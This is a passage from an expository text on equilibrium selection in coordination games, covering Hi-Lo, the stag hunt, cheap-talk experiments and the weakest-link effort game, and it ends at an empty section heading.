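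If team reasoning depends on identifying with the other player, people who feel closer to their partner should use it more. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, found some support for this in games with tied top payoffs. Among 632 people recruited online, those who felt closer to their partner made more of the choices that team reasoning recommends, but the correlation was only 0.18. Trying to create a sense of belonging, for example by using the phrase "your partner" in the instructions, had no clear effect. In a second experiment, 46% of people paired with strangers followed a team-reasoning strategy, compared with 21% of those paired with friends. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends may have relied instead on what they knew about each other.

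### Repeating the game with players who may forget

Two formal results show how players can reach the best equilibrium when the game is changed rather than the players' reasoning. Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin proved the first in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989). They considered two-player games in which one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other pair, as (2, 2) is in Hi-Lo.

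Repeating such a game is not enough by itself to make players choose the best equilibrium. If Ann and Ben plan to choose Low in every round whatever happens, neither can gain by trying High. Aumann and Sorin therefore assumed that each player sees a slight chance that the other is following a fixed rule based only on the last few rounds, rather than maximizing anything. The players consider every rule with a memory up to a certain length possible, including "always choose High". If the game continues for long enough, a pure equilibrium exists, and every pure equilibrium gives both players close to the best payoff on average.

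To see why, suppose the plan is to choose Low in every round, but Ann chooses High. Ben knows that a maximizing player would have followed the plan, so he concludes that she is following a fixed rule. He can experiment to discover which one, because a player with a short memory cannot punish him for long if an experiment fails. If Ann keeps choosing High, he eventually becomes confident that she will continue, and he joins her. Suppose this takes 50 rounds out of 1,000. Compared with following the plan, Ann loses 1 in each of the first 50 rounds and gains 1 in each of the other 950, for a net gain of 900. Choosing Low throughout is therefore not an equilibrium.

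The result could fail if Ben feared that Ann might punish one wrong move forever, because he might not dare to experiment. It covers only pure equilibria because, if the plan already involved choosing at random, an occasional High would not reveal that Ann was following a fixed rule.

### Taking turns to choose

Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui showed in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1997) that this doubt is unnecessary if the players move at different times. Suppose Ann can change her choice only in odd periods and Ben only in even ones. They see each other's choices and receive the payoffs from the table in every period. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is below 1. Lagunoff and Matsui also required the players' plans to be optimal from every point in the game, which excludes empty threats.

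Suppose it is Ann's turn and Ben's choice is High. Let m be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium gives from such a position, with later periods counting for less. If Ann chooses High, she gets 2 now, and Ben will then be in the same position that she was in. So

m ≥ (1 − δ) × 2 + δm,

which simplifies to m ≥ 2. Since 2 is the highest payoff in the game, the players must both choose High from then on.

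Now suppose Ben's choice is Low. If Ann switches to High, she loses 1 in this period, but Ben will join her in the next, so she will gain 1 in every later period. Those gains are worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 if δ is above 1/2. Waiting for Ben to switch first would only delay them. Patient players therefore leave Low at the first opportunity, and there is no equilibrium in which they stay there.

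Here Ann's choice is already in place when Ben makes his, whereas if they chose simultaneously, she could only hope that he would expect High from her next time. The argument also needs the players to have identical payoffs, because it uses the same m for both. If their payoffs can vary independently, a player can punish the other without suffering equally, and a theorem by the economist Prajit Dutta implies that patient players can sustain many other outcomes.

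### When two best equilibria tie

Suppose we replace High with two options, Red and Blue. Ann and Ben get 2 each if both choose Red or both choose Blue, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. The Red and Blue equilibria tie for best, so neither payoff-dominates the other. "What should we do?" has two equally good answers, and a player who expects the other to choose at random is indifferent between Red and Blue.

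If the players cannot tell which colour the other will choose, aiming for a best equilibrium may not be worthwhile. Choosing a colour at random gives them a match half the time and an average payoff of 1, the same as both choosing Low. If matching on Low paid 1.5, they would do better to choose Low, although Red and Blue both dominate it.

The two results about repeated play still imply a high payoff, but they don't determine which colour the players will end up with. If the players take turns, the second can copy the first. If they choose simultaneously, they can each pick a colour at random until they match, which takes two rounds on average, and then stay with that colour. Both methods require seeing the other player's choice, so neither helps people who play only once.

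In a single game, the players need a focal point, such as one colour that stands out. Gauthier suggested that they could then see their options as choosing what stands out or ignoring it and picking at random. If Red stands out and both choose it for that reason, they get 2 each. If either picks at random, they match half the time and average 1 each. Choosing what stands out is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the new game is even easier than Hi-Lo. But the players could also choose the colour that doesn't stand out, which gives them 2 each if both do it, and the payoffs give no reason to exclude that option.

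Ann and Ben must also agree on what stands out. Faillo and colleagues calculate how closely they must agree in a game with two tens and a nine. Suppose each player independently identifies one particular ten as the more prominent with probability r. They then match with probability r² + (1 − r)². Aiming at a ten is as good as both choosing the nine only if this probability is at least 90%, which requires r to be at least about 95%.

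## The stag hunt: a best equilibrium that is risky to aim for

The best equilibrium is the safer one to aim for in Hi-Lo but the riskier one in the stag hunt. The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below are from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

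| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A player who switches alone drops from 9 to 8 if both were hunting stag, and from 7 to 0 if both were hunting hare, so both outcomes are strict equilibria. There are no other pure equilibria. Each player gets more at the stag equilibrium than anywhere else in the table, so it is best for both, payoff-dominant and efficient.

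Let p be the probability that Ben hunts stag. Ann expects 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p from hare, so hunting stag is at least as good for her only if p is at least 7/8. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, she expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. The product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 1 × 1 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 7 × 7 = 49 at the hare equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates.

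Brian Skyrms points out in *The Stag Hunt* that each player's rational choice in this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, depends on what they believe about the other player.

### The case for aiming at stag

Both players want to hunt stag together, and both know it. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes an argument based on Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If Ann and Ben could talk, they would persuade each other to hunt stag. Since they know this, they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Harsanyi and Selten chose stag too, because their 1988 theory gives payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. Team reasoning also leads to stag.

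Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group, when the task was to explain what each player should do. They also doubt that the best equilibrium is always the intuitive choice. Suppose you can accept a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. If you accept, you gain on average only if the stranger is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

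Payoff dominance does not depend on the size of the risk. If hunting stag together paid 8.01 instead of 9, it would still select stag, even though Ann would need to be more than 99.8% sure that Ben would hunt stag to justify doing so herself, and would gain only a hundredth of a point if he did.

### Axioms for risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from four axioms for games with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria. As van Damme sets them out, they are:

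- **Completeness.** Either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or they tie.
- **Symmetry.** If the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, the equilibria tie.
- **Best-reply invariance.** If two games have the same best replies to every belief, they have the same risk-dominant equilibrium.
- **Monotonicity.** If an equilibrium wins or ties, and one player's payoff there rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it wins.

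Together these conditions imply that we should compare the products of the losses. Best-reply invariance lets us subtract from Ann's payoffs any amount that depends only on Ben's choice, because this never changes her best reply. Doing this for both players, we can turn the payoffs for failing to match into zeros, so that each player's payoff at each equilibrium equals their loss from deviating from it. If the products of the losses are equal, changing the units of one player's payoffs turns the game into a version of the concert game, where symmetry requires a tie. If one equilibrium has a larger product, monotonicity selects that equilibrium.

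In Aumann's game, this means subtracting 8 from a player's payoffs whenever the other hunts stag:

| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: hare** | 0, 0 | 7, 7 |

This is a game of Hi-Lo in which hare is High, so even payoff dominance now selects hare. Yet Ann's best reply to any belief about Ben is the same as before. Payoff dominance therefore selects different equilibria in two games with the same best replies, so anyone who accepts best-reply invariance must reject payoff dominance.

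A defender of payoff dominance can reject the axiom instead. The amounts subtracted don't affect what Ann should do given her beliefs, but they may affect those beliefs. The 9s in the original table might draw both players' attention to stag, as a prominent label would. But then the payoffs work as a focal point, and whether they succeed depends on how people think, not on what rationality requires.

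Harsanyi and Selten's step-by-step procedure for larger games gives the same result as the axioms here. It starts by supposing that Ben assigns some probability z to stag being the solution, and that Ann considers every z between 0 and 1 equally likely. Ben would hunt stag only if z were above 7/8, so Ann expects him to hunt stag with probability 1/8, and her best reply is hare. Van Damme and Carlsson find this starting point somewhat arbitrary, since nothing explains why Ann should consider every z equally likely.

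### Slight doubt about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme tried to derive the players' doubts from something more basic. In their model, now known as a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small error. Van Damme gives this example:

| | Ben: stag | Ben: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **Ann: hare** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

The number x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 4. Each player sees x plus a small error of their own, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. If Ben hunts stag with probability p, Ann expects 4p from stag and x + p from hare, so she expects 3p − x more from stag. Stag is therefore better for her whatever Ben does if x is below 0, and hare is better whatever he does if x is above 3. If x is between 0 and 3, the game has two strict equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare,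 and both players do better in the stag equilibrium.

Suppose Ann's reading of x is exactly 0. Ben's reading is equally likely to be lower or higher than hers, and if it is lower, he hunts stag. She therefore expects him to hunt stag with probability at least 1/2, which makes stag better for her by at least 1.5. Because of this margin, she also hunts stag if her reading is slightly above 0.

Ben can work this out, and the same reasoning applies to him, so both players hunt stag for readings up to some number c above 0. A player whose reading is exactly c again expects the other to hunt stag with probability at least 1/2, so stag is better by at least 1.5 − c. As long as c is below 1.5, the range in which both hunt stag keeps growing.

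The same reasoning works downwards from 3. Players with readings above 3 hunt hare, so a player whose reading is exactly 3 expects the other to hunt stag with probability at most 1/2. Hare is then better by at least 1.5, and repeating the argument extends the range in which both hunt hare down to 1.5. Each player therefore hunts stag if their reading is below 1.5 and hare if it is above.

Risk dominance switches at the same point. A player's loss from deviating alone is 3 − x at the stag equilibrium and x at the hare equilibrium. These losses are equal when x = 3/2. If x is 2, the players hunt hare and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both hunted stag. Varying the payoffs for hunting hare in Aumann's game in the same way gives a cut-off of 4, far below the 7 in his table.

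The cut-off stays at 3/2 however small the errors are. Suppose x is 2 and no error exceeds 0.1. Both players then know that x is well below 3, but this isn't common knowledge. If Ann reads 2, Ben could read as much as 2.2, and someone who reads 2.2 must allow that the other could read 2.4, and so on up to 3, where hare is the better choice whatever the other player does. Smaller errors make this chain longer, but it still reaches 3.

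In *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) generalize the argument to games with more strategies. They call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their part. In Aumann's game, hare is 1/8-dominant and stag is only 7/8-dominant. The paper proves that a lack of common knowledge selects an equilibrium if its p is below the "belief potential", a number that depends on the players' information.

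These results show what fully rational players with these particular doubts would do. The reasoning needs many steps, but level-k explanations of other experiments suggest that people take only a few. Van Damme and Carlsson also warn that other kinds of uncertainty about payoffs can lead to very different results, much as the outcome of Nash's demand game depends on how the limit is blurred.

The justifications can also disagree when there are more than two players. Suppose a stag hunt needs all three hunters and each gets 1 if they succeed, while a hare is worth x. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects stag if x is below about 0.38, but players who are slightly unsure of the payoffs choose stag only if x is below 1/3.

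### Counting mistakes

Players who reason very little may also end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed this for populations whose members learn and make mistakes much as they do in Young's bargaining model. Van Damme explains that the risk-dominant equilibrium survives in the long run because its strategies are best replies to a wider range of behaviour, so mistakes upset it less easily.

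Suppose nine people each hunt once a season with every other member of the group. Each chooses the best reply to what the other eight did last season, and repeats their own last choice if the two options are equally good. Stag is the better choice only if all eight of the others hunted it last season.

If everyone has been hunting stag, two people mistakenly hunting hare in the same season are enough to end the practice. The other seven see that only six of their eight partners hunted stag, so they switch to hare. If everyone has been hunting hare, eight people must mistakenly hunt stag in the same season for the group to switch. If each person has a 5% chance of making a mistake each season, a group that hunts stag switches to hare after about 14 seasons on average, while a group that hunts hare takes about three billion seasons to switch to stag.

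Larger groups need more simultaneous mistakes to switch from one equilibrium to the other. In a group of 81, it takes 11 to leave stag and 71 to leave hare. If each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, even stag hunting lasts for more than a billion seasons on average. In the very long run the group still hunts hare most of the time, but a group that starts out hunting stag could continue for longer than any period we would want to predict.

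The wait is much shorter if people hunt only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters live in a ring and each hunts with the two people next to them. A person with one neighbour who hunts stag and one who hunts hare does better with hare. So if two adjacent people switch to hare by mistake, they will keep hunting hare. Their other neighbours will join them, and hare hunting will spread around the ring, whatever its size.

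### Would a promise help?

Aumann argued that even if Ann and Ben promise each other beforehand to hunt stag, their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". If Ann intends to hunt stag, she wants Ben to do the same, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she intends to hunt hare, she still wants him to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Ben can't infer from it which she intends to hunt.

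The argument depends on the difference between 8 and 7, which is a positive spillover of the kind that guarantees a best equilibrium in games with strategic complements. Here it also gives a player who plans to hunt hare a reason to lie.

Aumann's argument weakens the tacit-bargaining case for hunting stag. If a real conversation could not persuade Ann and Ben to hunt stag, imagining one could not persuade them either. But the argument doesn't show that they would hunt hare. If they already trusted each other, they would hunt stag without needing to promise anything.

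In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten concluded from the argument that if payoff dominance is part of rationality, a theory has to assume it from the start, since communication cannot produce it. Further thought about the same argument later convinced Harsanyi to drop payoff dominance and use only risk dominance, as he does in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995). His new theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from this how likely each equilibrium is, and selects the most likely one.

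Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient equilibria and the view that nobody should ever believe it. They accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talking would still do a lot to help the hunters coordinate on stag, because Ann's promise to hunt stag is self-committing. If she expects Ben to believe her, she expects him to hunt stag, and her best reply is to keep her word. But the promise is not self-signalling, because she would want to make it even if it were false.

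Farrell had suggested in 1988 that it matters whether Ann chooses what to hunt before or after she speaks. Aumann's argument is compelling if she has already chosen, but if she speaks first, the prospect of being believed may lead her to choose stag.

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain how promises could work between players who think only a few steps ahead. They assume that people tell the truth unless they gain by lying. A level-1 player expects the other to choose at random but report the choice honestly. A level-1 listener therefore believes a promise to hunt stag. A level-1 speaker expects the listener to ignore the message, and so announces hare and hunts it. A level-2 speaker expects to be believed, and so promises stag and hunts it. With Aumann's payoffs, any two players who both think at least two steps ahead hunt stag together. Without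 this preference for honesty, messages would have no effect in the model.

### Three experiments with messages

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested messages in a stag hunt. Hunting stag paid each player 1,000 if both did it and paid nothing to a player who did it alone, while hunting hare always paid 800. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the stag equilibrium 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce an intention, and 90% when both could. But Aumann's argument doesn't apply to this game, because a player who hunts hare earns the same amount whatever the other does.

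Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, therefore compared these payoffs with others to which it does apply. Subjects in Manchester played ten rounds with a different partner each time, and in some sessions both partners announced their intentions first. In all three versions of the game shown in the table, hunting stag together paid 1,000 and hunting it alone paid nothing.

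| Hare pays, if the other hunts hare / stag | Confidence needed to hunt stag | Announcements of stag | Both hunted stag after both announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 800 | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 700 / 900 | 87.5% | 81% | 25% |
| 900 / 700 | 75% | about half | 72% |

Without messages, pairs reached the stag equilibrium only 2% of the time in the first version and 5.5% in the second. Messages raised this to 70% in the first version but only 18.5% in the second, where a player who hunts hare earns more if the other hunts stag. Subjects announced stag about equally often in both versions, but they were much less likely to do what they had announced in the second, as we would expect from Aumann's argument. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable plan in the second version was to announce stag and hunt hare.

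Messages also did some harm in the second version, where partners hunted different animals 47% of the time with messages and 27% without. By these figures, the average payoff fell slightly, from about 649 without messages to 638 with them, although more pairs reached the best equilibrium.

The comparison is imperfect because the second version also requires more confidence in the other player. But subjects behaved similarly in both versions when they could not send messages, so the extra risk alone probably does not explain such a large difference.

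In the third version, a player who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt hare too, so has no reason to promise stag. Promises to hunt stag were fairly reliable, but subjects made fewer of them, and most pairs hunted hare. Clark and colleagues suggest that the 900 from hunting hare together was too close to 1,000 to make stag worth trying. Credible messages can help players reach either the better or the worse equilibrium.

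Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got very different results in Barcelona, where only one player sent written messages. Hunting stag together paid 90, hunting hare together paid 70, and hunting hare while the other hunted stag paid 80. Only the payoff from hunting stag alone varied. The last three columns show how often pairs reached the stag equilibrium.

| Payoff from stag alone | Confidence needed | No message | Message, then action | Action, then message |
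|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 21% | 84% | – |
| 10 | 86% | 13% | 88% | 38% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 17% | 86% | – |

Aumann's argument applies to all three games, the last of which uses his payoffs multiplied by ten. One-way messages still brought most pairs to the stag equilibrium, and the level of risk made little difference.

Putting a promise in writing wasn't enough to make subjects keep it. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those who promised kept their word.

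To test Farrell's suggestion, Charness had some senders record their action before writing the message, and told the receivers about this order. The receivers still knew nothing about the action except what the message claimed, so in theory the order should not obviously matter. The success rate nevertheless fell from 88% to 38%. Senders still announced stag 82% of the time, but only 57% of those who announced it had chosen it, far below the 86% that receivers needed.

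The groups varied widely around the 38% average. Of the six that played this version, two hunted stag almost all the time, two soon hunted hare almost all the time, and two remained mixed. With so few groups, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages on the most conservative statistical test, but they did differ significantly from those in which the message came first.

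### Why the experiments disagree

Charness ran the second version of Clark and colleagues' game with one-way written messages. Pairs reached the stag equilibrium 84% of the time, compared with 18.5% in Manchester, so different payoffs do not explain why the two studies' results differ. The remaining differences are the number of players who could send messages, the use of paper instead of computers, and the subjects themselves. We can't tell from these experiments which of these mattered.

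Two-way messages may make promises harder to believe when each player has a reason to lie, because Ann must then judge both whether Ben believed her and whether his promise was sincere. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, where neither player has a reason to lie, two promises worked better than one. Ellingsen and Östling's model also predicts this for Aumann's payoffs, as long as fewer than two thirds of players are at level 1. The model therefore fits Cooper and colleagues' results better than it fits the contrast between Manchester and Barcelona.

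Trust can also sustain itself. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs, senders who announced stag hunted it 89% of the time, just above the 87.5% needed to make believing them worthwhile. In Manchester, players hunted stag only half the time even after both had announced it, so suspicion was sensible. Subjects in both places had good reason to continue as they were. A small initial difference in trust could therefore have grown into a large difference in results, as may have happened among the six groups whose senders acted first.

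### What predicts whether people hunt stag

In early experiments where players could not exchange messages, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, found that players did not always reach the best equilibrium. Changing the payoffs for a strategy that no player had reason to use could also affect which equilibrium they reached. According to Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, many researchers took two influential early sets of experiments to mean that coordination failure is common in the laboratory.

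Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, reanalysed eight stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects, in which players sent no messages and changed partners. They asked how well the size of stag's "basin of attraction" predicts behaviour. That size is the highest probability of the other player hunting hare at which stag is still a best reply. Stag is risk-dominant if the size is above 1/2, and in Aumann's game it is 1/8.

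Subjects hunted stag more often in games with a larger basin, and this relationship became stronger with experience. Risk dominance alone predicted their choices less well. In the two sets of payoffs that made stag risk-dominant, most subjects hunted it by the eighth round. But where hare was risk-dominant, the share who hunted stag in that round ranged from none to everyone across sessions. Stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often, which seems to explain some of this variation.

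Most of the earlier games had basins of similar size, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of sizes. In each of 15 rounds, subjects played 16 stag hunts on the same screen. The payoffs were always 90 for hunting stag together and 60 for hunting hare together, but they varied when players chose differently. The table shows the share who hunted stag in the last round, with the size of the basin in brackets.

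| Hare pays, if the other hunts stag | Stag alone pays 40 | Stag alone pays 30 | Stag alone pays 20 | Stag alone pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| 65 | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| 45 | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
| 25 | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

Payoff dominance predicts stag in every cell and is wrong in most of them. Risk dominance does better but is also sometimes wrong. Half of the subjects hunted stag in the top-left game, where the basin is only 0.20, while 40% did so in a game where stag is risk-dominant with a basin of 0.53. Even when the basin favoured stag, results could vary widely between sessions of the same game. In the bottom-right game, more than 90% hunted stag in one session and fewer than 20% in another.

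Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain these results. Some subjects earned chances in a lottery instead of money, a method used in Roth and Malouf's bargaining experiments that should remove the effect of disliking risk. By the last round, these subjects' behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the others in any of the 16 games.

The setting made more difference. Subjects who played just one of these games hunted stag much more often than those who played it alongside 15 others. In the game with a basin of 0.38, stag became more common with experience, even though hare was risk-dominant. To test whether 16 games were too much to think about, Dal Bó and colleagues made the single game more complicated by adding three intermediate choices. This had little effect, which suggests that the other games mattered in some other way, perhaps by influencing what people expected of each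 other.

Trying to help the hunters by making stag safer or more rewarding can backfire, according to *The Value of a Coordination Game* (Kets, Kager and Sandroni, 2022). In the paper's theory, each player starts with an impulse to choose one action, considers that the other also has an impulse, and revises the choice until no further revision is needed. Paying people to hunt stag makes them more likely to do so, but if it persuades only some of them, they will often choose different actions instead of settling on the poor equilibrium.

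Aumann's payoffs show how much players can lose this way. If everyone hunts hare, each player gets 7. If each player independently hunts stag with probability q, the average payoff is 8q² − 6q + 7, which is below 7 when q is between 0 and 3/4. Suppose a subsidy of 1 per stag hunter persuaded half of the players to hunt stag. Players would average 6 from hunting and 0.5 from the subsidy, for a total of 6.5, so they would be worse off than before even without counting the cost of the subsidy.

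## The weakest-link game: ranked equilibria in groups

In the stag hunt, Ann takes a risk on one other person, but in a larger group she may have to rely on everyone. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) gives the example of a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. They would all like it to start on time, but waiting wastes time, so each wants to arrive just when the last of the others does. If they all expect the meeting to start ten minutes late, they all come ten minutes late.

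Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game with this structure. Each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars,

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Economists call this the weakest-link or minimum-effort game because the lowest effort limits what everyone gains from the group's work. The table shows a player's payoffs for three of the seven effort levels.

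| Own effort | Lowest of the others: 7 | Lowest of the others: 4 | Lowest of the others: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If everyone else chooses the same effort, going one level higher costs a player 10 cents and leaves the minimum unchanged. Going one level lower saves 10 cents but reduces the minimum, which costs 20. Either way the player loses 10 cents, and larger deviations lose more, so every common effort is a strict equilibrium. If efforts differ, anyone above the minimum could save money by moving down to it, so the game has no other pure equilibria.

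When everyone chooses effort e, each player earns $0.60 + $0.10e, which rises from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. All players therefore rank the seven equilibria in the same order. The equilibrium at effort 7 is best for everyone, as the theorem on strategic complements and positive spillovers implies, and no other outcome of the game pays any player more.

### What large groups and pairs did

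*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiment in detail. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16, usually for ten rounds, without communicating. After each round the experimenters normally announced only the group's lowest effort. In a few sessions they announced everyone's effort, which seems to have made little difference.

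First choices varied widely, and effort then fell quickly. According to *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006), the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups after the third round. By the tenth round, 72% of subjects were choosing effort 1. If everyone in a group does so, the group earns little more than half of what it could.

The subjects understood the game. Some groups went on to play a version in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 could never lower a subject's payoff. In the first round of that version 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84% of subjects were choosing 1.

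Some of the same people then played in pairs, with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, and 12 of the 14 pairs settled on the best equilibrium. Among those who changed partners every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Keeping the same partner makes experimenting worthwhile. If Ann and Ben have both been choosing 3, she can try 7 for a round. This costs her 40 cents if he stays at 3, but if he follows, she earns 40 cents more than before in every later round. In a group of 15 stuck at 3, the others wouldn't see her extra effort, because the announced minimum would still be 3. Crawford thinks that only the subjects in fixed pairs considered how their choices would influence later rounds, while the others used past results mainly to predict others' next choices.

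### Why group size matters

The game has the same set of equilibria for any number of players, but experimental results vary with group size. Weber compiled the lowest efforts in the fifth round of several experiments with versions of this game. The last column of the table shows the calculated probability that nobody chooses a low effort, which is (1 − ε)ⁿ if each of n players independently chooses one with probability ε. The calculation uses an ε of 5% and, in the last row, a group of 15.

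| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 | Chance that nobody chooses low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 74% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 46% |

The results worsen much faster than the chance in the last column because players also respond to the risk that somebody will choose low. Raising one's effort by a level costs 10 cents for certain and brings 20 cents only if all the others choose at least the new level, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that is above one half. Suppose each of the others chooses 7 with probability 95% and 1 otherwise. In a pair, Ann can be 95% sure that the other player will choose 7, so she should choose 7 too. In a group of 15, the probability that all 14 others choose 7 is only 49%, so her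 best reply is 1. Others who reason the same way will also choose 1, so the fear of a low choice is self-fulfilling.

This rule also explains why effort falls in large groups but not in random pairs. Suppose people's choices are spread evenly from 1 to 7. In a pair, the best reply is 4, the median choice, so efforts have no general tendency to rise or fall. In a group of three it is 3, and in a group of 15 it is 1, because the chance that the other 14 members all choose at least 2 is only 12%. In general, a member of a group of 15 should aim for an effort that about 95% of people would match or exceed. If everyone does this, efforts fall towards the bottom of the range, and the next round's choices start from there.

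The best equilibrium is strict, but it is less robust than that word can suggest. If one of 15 people lowers their effort from 7 to 1, that person's payoff falls from $1.30 to $0.70, but everyone else's falls to $0.10. The deviator then earns seven times as much as anyone else. Crawford points out that in a large group, a single switch is enough to make low effort pay more than high effort. In a large population that meets in random pairs, a few such people would hardly affect average payoffs.

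The outcome depends on how easily one person can spoil it, not just on the size of the group. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game for groups of nine in which payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum, so one person's low choice could do little damage. A player earned more when the median was higher and lost money by choosing an effort far from it. Each group settled on the equilibrium at or near its first median, so effort neither collapsed nor rose to the best equilibrium.

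### What the potential favours

Like the three-firm adoption game, this one has an exact potential, which measures the players' incentives:

P = 0.20 × (lowest effort) − 0.10 × (sum of all efforts).

If all n players choose effort e, this becomes (0.20 − 0.10n) × e. With more than two players it falls as e rises, so it is highest when everyone chooses 1. With 15 players it is −1.30 at effort 1 and −9.10 at effort 7. With two players it is zero whatever effort they both choose.

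We can see why by moving a group of 15 between adjacent equilibria, one player at a time. When the group moves up, each of the first 14 players loses 10 cents by moving, because the minimum has not yet changed. Only the last player gains, also by 10 cents. When the group moves down, the first player loses 10 cents by moving and each of the other 14 gains 10 cents. In a pair, one player loses and one gains in either direction. Risk dominance also favors neither equilibrium when a pair chooses between efforts 1 and 7, because a player who deviates alone loses 60 cents at either one.

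Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, give a reason to care about the potential by assuming that players choose efforts with higher payoffs more often but make mistakes. The game then has a single equilibrium pattern of choices, which maximizes a version of the potential that allows for mistakes. As mistakes become rare, this pattern approaches an outcome analogous to the risk-dominant one in a two-by-two game. Honda (2015), in *Games with the Total Bandwagon Property*, notes that the two-player version in the 1990 experiment is a knife-edge case under both approaches.

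If the reward for each unit of the minimum is a and the cost of each unit of effort is b, the potential along the line of common efforts is (a − nb) × e. It is greatest at the highest effort if n is below a/b, which is 2 here. If effort cost 1 cent instead of 10, this would be true for groups of up to 19, although the equilibria would still be the same seven. Laboratory groups do make less effort when effort costs more. Li (2023), in *Coordinating with Incomplete Information*, uses the potential to predict that not knowing each other's payoffs will lower players' effort at first but make a negligible difference once they settle on an equilibrium.

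The potential fits the fall in effort in large groups and the lack of a trend in random pairs. It doesn't explain why fixed pairs so often reached effort 7, since it ranks all seven equilibria equally for them. It also doesn't explain people's first choices. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking in Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Coordination Games*, compared several theories with those choices. Among theories in which people aim for an equilibrium but make errors, the best equilibrium fitted better than the risk-dominant or the safest one. Many people therefore seem to aim for the best equilibrium at first, then move away from it because of what they see in the first few rounds.

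A group's history can matter for longer than the potential suggests. Crawford fitted a learning model to the experiments and found that subjects' uncertainty about each other started high and declined to zero. This uncertainty pushes effort down in large groups, but once it is gone, a group stays at whatever equilibrium it has reached. A large group could therefore stay at a high-effort equilibrium if its effort did not fall too far in the early rounds.

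### Growing a group slowly

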